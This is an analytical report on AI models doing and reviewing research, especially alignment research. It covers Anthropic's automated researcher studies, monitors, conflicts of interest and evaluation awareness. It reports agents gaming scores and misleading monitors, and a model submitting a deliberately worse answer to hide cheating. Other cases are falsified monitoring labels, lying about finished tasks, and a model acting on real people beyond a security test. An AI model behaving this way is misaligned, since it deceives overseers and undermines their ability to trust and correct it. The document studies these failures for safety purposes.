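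Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on that kind of open-ended work and graded the results by hand. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as planning a research project, and judged their work by the standards they would apply to a colleague. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the first round covered six models and 11 tasks. The leading models averaged 65% of the marks. Hong and her colleagues note that grading this way takes more work than most standard benchmarks, which usually stick to tasks that are easy to grade.

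The extra work proved useful in the next round, in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Someone relying on that easier measure would have missed the 17-point difference. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the key findings. A reviewer who skims a well-written paper could easily overlook these faults.

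Epoch's test is better evidence about a model's research ability than a multiple-choice score, but it is small, and its graders may have been a little strict because they were deciding whether a machine could do their own jobs.

Theoretical physics lies somewhere between mathematics and experiment, because a calculation can have a definite answer without a formal proof. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of less than $3 per calculation. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, so checking an answer by having an expert redo the calculation could cost hundreds of times more than producing it.

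Comparing a model's answer with a human solution, if one exists, takes less work than checking it from scratch, but the human solution may be wrong too. If the two disagree, an expert at least knows where to look. Agreement is less informative because a person and a model can make the same plausible mistake.

### Can models do the reviewing?

Models might save scarce expert time by reviewing the papers that other models write, and conferences have begun to try this. For the 2026 conference, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a Google Gemini-based tool that its developers had optimised for mathematical rigour. Authors got the comments before they submitted, so they could fix mistakes before any reviewer spent time on them. Authors can also tell most quickly whether a supposed mistake is real.

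STOC 2027 also lets reviewers use models, with the authors' consent, and holds the reviewers responsible for every review. The organisers suggest using models to check correctness, search for earlier work and explain technical points, but expect people to make the judgements. Other conferences are still working out the limits. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) relax that conference's ban on AI-generated text in papers and promise clearer boundaries for AI in reviewing.

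ICML enforced its limits in 2026, when it rejected the 497 papers by reviewers who had broken a promise not to use language models. The penalty was severe, but ICML had good reason to care. If three reviewers paste a paper into the same model, the person deciding on it receives three reviews that express roughly the same opinion. Enforcement also added work, because people had to check the flagged reviews by hand. Since so many reviewers broke an explicit promise, a ban will probably be hard to maintain as submissions grow.

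An open system might work better, with a model filtering papers first and people reading those that pass. As a rough guide to how such a filter would perform, Lu and colleagues reported that Sakana AI's Automated Reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66% and let through 52% of bad papers, which implies that it accepted about 84% of good ones.

If a quarter of STOC's 1,665 submissions, or 416, deserve a place, the filter would pass about 350 of these and 650 of the others. People would then read 1,000 papers instead of 1,665, and reviewing time would fall from 39,960 hours to about 24,000. No human reviewer would read the other 66 good papers. That is a real loss, but human reviewers also turn down many good papers. By the same arithmetic, those in the earlier experiment accepted only about half of the papers they should have.

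This estimate probably overstates how well the filter works. Lu and colleagues tested it on machine-learning papers, and it might do worse on long proofs. Authors would also adapt by running the filter, or something similar, and having a model rewrite a paper until it passes, at almost no cost. Hong's results in November also showed that models preferred their own output to better human work. A filter with that bias would let through the machine-written papers it was supposed to thin out.

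Looking for specific errors is a safer job for a model than deciding which papers are good. A reviewer can check in a few minutes a model's report that the inequality on page 14 fails when *n* = 2, but if the model reports that a 60-page proof is correct, she has to read all 60 pages to find out whether it missed something. Conferences could therefore run several models on each submission and send the authors every objection, with a deadline to answer. Reviewers would then start with a paper whose authors had already dealt with the objections, and could spend more of their eight hours judging whether the result is new and worth knowing.

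## What changes when models carry out and draft alignment research?

AI companies now give their models a growing share of alignment research. The companies apply this research to the next models they train, so an error that reviewers miss can end up in the safeguards on a widely used system, whereas a wrong proof mostly wastes the time of people who try to build on it.

### How much of the research do models do?

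In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic had its own models rate the work, so Claude was in effect assessing its own work. People still supervised the work Claude led.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. The company hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects to use it for alignment research too.

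A November post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), measures how often agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 46% of the time in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

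OpenAI estimated both the success rates and how long each task would take a person. It counted only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so the success rates could rise simply because researchers learned what to delegate. OpenAI has also expressed the agents' work in working days, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work the company delegates, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

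Amounts of code are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, concluded from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as compact as the old. A commenter on the version Kwa posted on the forum LessWrong considered a researcher who spends half her time coding and half on other work. If every project needs both in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the number of projects she finishes and the amount of code she produces. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that she is working differently, perhaps by coding many ideas she would once have dropped.

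For an outside assessment, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

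METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers can't check its estimate of the acceleration. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which a lot of alignment research lacks.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

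In April 2026 Anthropic published a direct test of whether models can do alignment research. The test concerned how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisor, a problem people may face with future models. Researchers simulate this situation by having a weak model teach a strong one, which is called weak-to-strong supervision.

The models in the main experiment had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The weak teacher labelled many pairs of replies, some of them wrongly, and the strong student trained on those labels. In the worst case, the student only learns to copy its teacher, mistakes included. Ideally, it matches the score it would have reached by training on correct labels, which is called the ceiling.

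The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score).

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 80. A student that scores 60 has a PGR of 0, and one that scores 80 has a PGR of 1. A PGR of 0.23 means a score of 60 + 0.23 × 20 = 64.6, while 0.97 means 79.4.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two human researchers on the team spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and achieved a top score of 0.23. Nine research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

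Each agent had its own isolated workspace, the human team's code, and a server that scored its results. The agents posted findings on a shared forum and could copy one another's code. The team gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as looking at the student's internal workings or reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human PGR. A fixed workflow also hurt their performance, because it made them run full experiments before they had tried the idea in a small test.

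The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent new methods while the two people tuned existing ones. Two people working eight hours a day for a week also put in only 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The comparison is fairer on cost. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, those 112 hours would cost $16,800, so the agents achieved far more for a similar amount of money.

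The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, and some exploited this. A PGR of 0.97 therefore partly measures how well they fitted that test, so the results on other data are more informative.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team applied two of the agents' best methods to judging mathematical answers and computer code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained judgment, which was much poorer for code.

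The researchers then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's real training systems. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

The method treats each of the weak teacher's labels as evidence that may be wrong. It first prompts the untrained strong model, in several wordings, to pick the better reply. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on pairs of that kind and uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's answers. The student trains on the resulting probabilities, and the program repeats the calculation twice with the student's improved judgments.

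For example, suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better. The teacher chooses B, and is right 60% of the time on such pairs. The probability that A is better is then

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 61%,

so the method overrules the teacher. But if the strong model had given A only 52%, the result would be 42%, and the teacher's label would stand.

Something like the second case happened with Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's own data, the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences poorly, because they made the model answer with a single letter and didn't let it reason first. They may be right, and one failed attempt with one method is weak evidence that the approach can't work. But it was the study's only test on a model that people actually used.

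The published accounts differ on which method was tried on a production model. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both call it the agents' most effective method. In the full write-up, Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the top ideas and give it a PGR of 0.78, well below the record of 0.97. So the trial doesn't show how the record-setting method would do on a production model.

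### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In a follow-up in August with a more practical aim, Anthropic had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking).

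The gap here runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect score, which is a harder target than the ceiling in the April study. For most failures, the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and the team combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. A method that makes no progress on one of its benchmarks scores zero overall.

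For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each repeated the same steps:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, and choose a method.
2. Describe it in a short paper with at least five references, before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, also running Claude, which rejects forbidden shortcuts such as training on the benchmark or copying answers from a stronger model.
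4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. Send it to a separate program for scoring, which disqualifies any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities.

Each of the ten failures had one further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool that uses one model to hold long, adversarial conversations with the model being tested. This is much better evidence of transfer than the April study had. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because the gains didn't generalise when agents optimised only one.

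The team also asked 28 people who had published on at least one of these failures to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could test an idea, look at the score and revise the idea about 150 times. Picking the highest of 150 scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If the scores of 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would on average be nearly eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger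 incentives, might have had better ideas.

Anthropic compared Claude's methods with human proposals on deception in two ways that are easy to confuse. It says that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, and that Claude closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human proposals. But the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of six researchers' proposals, good and bad. If both comparisons use the same measure, the best human proposal must have closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap, which is respectable for an idea its author never got to test.

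Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs with a human idea and found that these runs did about as well as 30 without one. They conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That is true only in a narrow sense, because every run began with a survey of published research, presumably written mostly by people. In a single trial on sycophancy, agents closed 20.7% of the gap without the survey, compared with 29.4% with it. The agents also stayed close to the literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used one published technique.

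### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The same report describes an early test of a situation companies may soon face, in which an existing model helps align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable and had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and it had to reduce all ten failures at once. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

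The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. Chen and colleagues compare this with published training recipes for open models, which used at least a hundred times as many. In its summary, Anthropic instead compares the solution with the company's own alignment procedure and reports that it was about 15,000 times more efficient.

Both efficiency claims need caution because Sonnet 5 was judged by the same score it optimised, the Petri score on ten known failures. Anthropic's full training has to deal with many other problems, including some that nobody has a test for, so it isn't very surprising that it needs more data. The result does show that a weaker model can find useful training data for a stronger one, which wasn't obvious beforehand.

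### Research without a score

Both studies used outcome-gradable problems, which are research problems where a program can score progress. An agent can try hundreds of ideas on such a problem and keep whatever works, so it doesn't need good judgment about which ideas are promising. Its supervisors can see that an idea raised the score without understanding the idea.

Much alignment research has no such score. Researchers write arguments about whether a safeguard will hold for more capable models. They develop threat models, which set out how an AI system could cause harm and what would have to go wrong first. They also decide what to measure. In the August study, for example, someone had to choose the benchmarks for deception and judge whether a model that does well on them is actually more honest.

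Suppose an agent writes a report on whether a monitoring system is safe to rely on. It lists six ways a model could evade the monitor, tests them all, and finds that the monitor catches 99% of attempts. Every experiment replicates and every reference is real. The report is still wrong if there is a seventh way. No program can check a threat model for missing threats the way Lean checks a proof for missing steps, so a reader has to think of the seventh way herself, which may be harder than writing the report was.

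Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated research is dangerous on tasks like this because flawed human judgment lets errors through. Chen and colleagues consider their own study comparatively safe because they used a benchmark to judge whether a method works. That is fair, although people chose the benchmarks and a language model graded the answers on some of them.

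Anthropic hopes to use the easy problems to make progress on the hard ones. If agents discovered a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train models to judge fuzzier work, such as how well somebody has planned a research project. But researchers can confirm that a method works only where they know the right answers. The April study's second method worked on chat and mathematics but failed on code. The team knew this because it had correct labels for the code, but it would have had none for threat models.

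### Should people hand it over?

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, a coauthor of the April study, argues for handing alignment research to models. He argues that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model with human-level research ability can too, and he thinks such a model is in sight. During 2025, Claude came to write almost all of the research code for Leike's colleagues and took over most of the reading of transcripts to see how models behave.

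Speed is also part of the case for using models in alignment research. If models speed up the development of more powerful models while people continue to do alignment research by hand, alignment research will fall behind. Wen and colleagues already describe human researchers as the bottleneck, because there are more promising directions than people to pursue them.

Leike's argument shows at most that a model could find the answer. People would also have to recognise it among many plausible wrong ones, and the model would have to be trying to help.

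The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses both conditions at length in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He describes two broad approaches to recognising good work. One is to evaluate the output, for instance with AI systems that help people find flaws in it. The other is to evaluate the process that produced the output, by studying how a model's training generalises to new tasks or by examining the model's internal workings. If researchers have good evidence that a model reasons honestly about questions they can check, they have some reason to trust it on questions they can't.

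Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first. Experiments are easier to evaluate than arguments, and agents could run a huge number of them to test and improve both approaches. People would then have better tools when they handed over the conceptual work. He separately considers scheming, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Scheming could undermine the evaluations.

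The plan's order seems right, and the two Anthropic studies are roughly what its first stage would look like. But the plan depends on methods developed on checkable questions still working on uncheckable ones. John Wentworth had already given a reason for doubt in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025). He argued that automated alignment is most likely to fail through "slop", research that looks good to the people in charge but doesn't hold up for stronger systems, rather than through scheming. A model could produce slop without intending any harm, just by learning what its readers find convincing.

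Someone who agrees with Carlsmith can reply that human researchers also produce slop, and that the field already has to cope with it. That is reasonable as long as people can read most of the new research. The reply gets weaker as the volume grows, because researchers usually discover a bad argument after several people have spent months working with it.

Researchers could test the disagreement with conceptual arguments whose flaws took experts years to find. They would check that the model had never been exposed to the criticism, then measure how often people find the flaw with and without the model's help. A large improvement would support Carlsmith's plan. If people with AI help became more confident without finding more flaws, that would support Wentworth.

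Observing what agents do now provides more modest evidence. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact has begun to analyse the logs of its own automated research. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the team presents three case studies and says it aims to find out how failures depend on the task, the choice of metric and the researcher's instructions. Logs are one advantage of automated research, because agents record every failed attempt by default, whereas human researchers seldom publish their failed ideas.

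### Where it appears and who signs it

Conference and arXiv rules don't apply to alignment research that appears only on company websites and forums. Anthropic published both studies on its Alignment Science blog, posted shorter summaries on its main site, and made the code public.

The April study has five human authors and the August study has three. Claude is on neither byline, although it proposed the methods, ran the experiments and analysed the results for the April study. ICMJE's criteria would lead to the same bylines, since people designed each study and can answer for it. The August paper also gives Chen's email address, so readers know whom to ask.

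A company blog has no outside editor. An editor who compared the summaries with the full reports might have asked why Anthropic's summary calls a method with a PGR of 0.78 the most effective, or why the baseline for the efficiency claim changes. Neither discrepancy affects the main results, but a journalist or policy adviser is much more likely to read the summary than the report, and the summaries don't name an author.

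On the forums, authors largely decide what to disclose. Kwa states at the top of his note on coding agents that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had, and that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. These two sentences are more useful than most of the formal declarations that journals collect, because they show readers which part to be careful with.

In March 2025, the moderators of LessWrong, which hosts much of the discussion of alignment, adopted a policy asking people not to post unedited or lightly edited output from a model. Authors could use a model as an assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the post. As a rough guide, the policy asked them to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. Posts on the Alignment Forum, a more selective site for technical work, also appear on LessWrong, so people who post there had reason to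 follow the same policy.

By that guide, a 3,000-word post needs an hour of its author's time. That is enough to read it several times and remove obvious errors, but not to repeat an experiment or look for a missing threat. The duty to vouch for everything requires more time, and is close to arXiv's rule that authors are responsible for the whole paper. It is harder to enforce on a forum where many people write under pseudonyms, because a pseudonymous author who is wrong may lose only their reputation on that site.

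The 1,601 short papers that Claude wrote in the August study don't fit any of these rules. Each had an abstract, a motivation and references. A second Claude monitor compared every paper with its code and rejected any that left out an important detail. The agents could not revise a paper after seeing the results, which is stricter than most human research practice. Chen and colleagues say the agents produced far more methods than people could inspect by rerunning them, so the only reviewer for most of these papers was another copy of the model that wrote them.

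## Can a model bias the research that decides how it is overseen?

In Anthropic's August study, copies of Claude acted much like an author reviewing her own paper. Developers use such research to decide how to train and test Claude's successors, so a model that takes part in it has something like a conflict of interest.

### A conflict that nobody can properly declare

A researcher has a conflict of interest when she has a reason to prefer one result to another, whether or not it affects her work. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company may run a fair trial of its drug, but journals still ask her to declare the shares so that readers can look more closely at any choice that favored the drug.

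Suppose Claude helps to test a monitor for catching Claude's own misbehaviour. If the study finds that the monitor works, the company may rely on it and give later models more freedom. COPE points out that a model can't declare a conflict of interest. The people who sign the paper can state that they used the model and who made it, but they can't fully declare the model's conflict because they don't know which results, if any, its training has inclined it towards.

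A model can at least write the words of a declaration. For its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review opens by acknowledging the conflict of interest in a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. That was accurate, but readers already knew it, whereas the doctor's declaration is useful because it tells readers something they couldn't have known.

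A model's errors can lean one way even if it owns no shares and wants nothing, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read two kilos light. Readers mainly need to know about that lean, so whether the model has a conflict of interest matters less. The errors needn't favour the model either. If reviewers reward alarming findings, a model trained on their approval may exaggerate the danger.

### Errors, habits and intent

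Bias in a model's research can come from ordinary errors, from habits the model picked up in training, or from deliberate distortion. There is plenty of evidence for errors and habits, and less for deliberate distortion.

In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This looks like a simple mistake, but mistakes of this kind make the model look safer than it is. People check the incidents that a search reports, so false alarms get corrected, but they rarely check the transcripts it passes over.

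Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that a model's errors may also be harder to spot than a person's. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A model can make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Training on human approval makes this worse because it removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

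That training can also teach a model to aim for approval itself. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models learn to follow the grader even against their developers' wishes. This is hard to observe because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

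The researchers therefore separated them artificially. They trained two copies of the same version of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. With an early version of o3, the copy taught that the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. With a version from late in o3's training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

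These versions of o3 had no safety training, the tasks were not alignment research, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Still, a research agent with the same habit would tend to report whatever it predicted its scoring program or reviewers would rate highly. Højmark and colleagues add that such a model may do very well on alignment tests, because those tests are also graded.

Anthropic reported in July 2026 that models from several developers had deliberately falsified AI-monitoring labels in case studies. Case studies show that this can happen, but not how often. Højmark and colleagues also cite the system card for Claude Mythos, which is the developer's published report on its tests of the new model. It describes a model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.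 The model was hiding its own cheating, but there is no sign that it was trying to weaken its own oversight.

### From the question to the test

Bias can enter a study before any experiment begins. In the August study, people chose the ten failures, and the agents mostly used published methods. Chen and colleagues report that, for power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

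They then added a filter that rejected any idea a language model judged insufficiently novel. The resulting method for power seeking did much better in Petri's adversarial conversations than the usual choice, though the one for sycophancy did worse. So for power seeking, at least, the agents' habits had made them miss a better idea. If agents also chose the questions, they might concentrate on failures that researchers have already studied and benchmarked. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models, and an agent that needs a score can't work on those.

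An agent that designs a test might reveal to the model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds an experiment to detect scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name. The model recognises the test and behaves well, so the study reports good behaviour. A human reviewer might read every line of the analysis without thinking about the file name.

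### When the model suspects a test

Models often suspect they are being tested, even without an obvious clue. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this and still behave as it otherwise would, so the figure doesn't show that 96% of the results were wrong.

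In an evaluation reported in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, an investigator examined transcripts of automated audits using tools that read a model's internal workings, and a judge then scored each transcript. The judge found that in 43% of them the model had treated the situation as a test and had let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the 43% figure and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without such an estimate readers can't correct the audit's results for this effect. By cheema's reading the judge was itself a model, so the 43% figure also depends partly on a model's judgement.

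In 9 of 43 runs of a UK AISI security test, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models knew they were being evaluated. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, but they differ on what the models would do elsewhere.

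Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, studied Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the same test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. This is a sensible rule, but evaluators still can't tell why a model behaves well when it suspects it is being tested.

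### Cheating for a better score

Agents in both Anthropic studies engaged in reward hacking while running experiments. In April, some tried many random variations of a method and kept the one that scored best by luck. Others found shortcuts in the data. On the mathematics problems, for example, the most common answer was often right, so a method could score well without learning anything from the weak teacher. Agents also obtained the answers to some test questions.

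Wen and colleagues write that none of them had predicted these hacks, and that the agents found new ones after the team patched the system. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Some of the shortcuts even worked on test questions that the team had deliberately made different from the training data, which is a standard way to catch them. The team therefore recommends testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

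In August, a monitor running Claude Opus 4.8 scanned the transcript behind each of the 1,601 methods, including the agent's written reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26, the agent reran the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten, it created training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to evade the monitor, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. Some transcripts fall into more than one category.

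None of the 39 was among the methods Chen and colleagues reported for the ten failures, and only one, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three. So the cheating the monitor found doesn't explain the study's main results. The 2.4% also shows that agents will sometimes break explicit rules when another model is checking them.

The monitor's count doesn't show how much cheating there was. If the monitor caught half of it, the true number is 78 transcripts, or about 5%. If it caught a tenth, the number is 390, or 24%. In its own tests, UK AISI checked a similar monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed. UK AISI still treats its counts as lower bounds.

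Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its reasoning. The agents often wrote down what they were doing, and one described rerunning a model as "just a lottery". The monitor also flagged another copy of itself. But if Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise some kind of shortcut as cheating, the agent won't mention it and the monitor won't look for it.

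People could test this by reading a random sample of the 1,562 transcripts that the monitor cleared. If they read 150 and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that it occurred in less than about 2% of the cleared transcripts, or roughly 31. The transcripts are long, so reading even this sample would take some time.

The figure also doesn't measure any wish to weaken oversight. The agents cheated to raise the score that the researchers had told them to raise. An agent with some other reason to make a safeguard look better than it was might leave very different traces.

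### Judging its own text

Researchers now routinely use models to grade other models' answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a model judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models' outputs. The models in Epoch AI's November tests showed a similar bias towards their own work.

A model's preference for its own text is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, the model may rate that text higher because it is actually better. Suppose Claude, as the judge, picks Claude's report over a rival's in 75% of cases. If experts who don't know which model wrote which report also pick Claude's in 73%, there is little bias. If they pick it in 55%, Claude's preference for its own text adds about 20 points. Without the experts, both cases look the same. Researchers have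 started to recheck earlier measurements for problems like this, for instance in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026).

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that labels showing who wrote a text can bias a judge in either direction. Hiding the author's name is therefore an obvious precaution, but it may not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can sometimes recognise authorship from subtle clues in the text.

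In the August study's Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both questioned the small models and judged their replies. Those models came from other companies, but Sonnet 4.6 was judging the results of training methods devised by another Claude model, and the two may well share ideas about what good behaviour looks like. A method that taught a small model to sound like Claude could therefore do better in such an audit than it deserved.

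### Claude's review of its own risk assessment

A model that writes up a study can misreport it. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding from OpenAI that GPT-5.5, given impossible coding tasks, lied about having completed them in 29% of samples. A research agent that did this could report that an experiment worked when it had not.

The August Risk Report put a model in a more responsible position. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted what the company knew. Claude took 24 minutes. It called the assessment candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

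- one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports";
- a mechanism for keeping evaluations out of the training data had repeatedly failed, so some had leaked in;
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a general description.

Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but said it had not had time to deal with the first two in more detail.

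This is better than a review that found nothing, and few outsiders would get access to so much internal material. But it is weak evidence that Claude is impartial about Claude. The company had asked for faults, so a sycophantic model would have found some, and most people probably expect moderate criticism from a good reviewer. A stronger test would be to plant serious omissions in several drafts without telling the model and count how many it reports.

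In February, Anthropic had relied on a different argument in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. The safety case included the claim that the model was unable to undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because of its limited reliability on complex tasks. That may have been true of Opus 4.6, but the argument weakens as models become more reliable, which is also when their assessments matter most.

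Leaving Claude out is not always practical. After Anthropic discovered the fourth security incident, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending a minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work to read them. The search found the four incidents again and no others as serious. This is mildly reassuring about Claude as a reviewer, although Anthropic already knew about those four.

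### People have interests too

Alignment researchers at AI companies also have a stake in the results. They may own shares, want a promotion, or have spent years on the method they are testing. Few people think this should disqualify them from the work, so holding a model to a higher standard may seem unfair.

There is some truth to this, and in one respect models are easier to check for bias than people are. A researcher can give a model, but not a colleague, the same report a thousand times, change only the company's name, and see whether the verdict changes.

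But people's interests differ, and their disagreements help expose mistakes. Claude's review of the Risk Report mentioned that senior staff had argued on both sides about whether to raise the company's estimate of the risk. A thousand copies of one model, by contrast, are likely to share the same biases. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten papers that share a hidden assumption and all suggest that the next model is not scheming.

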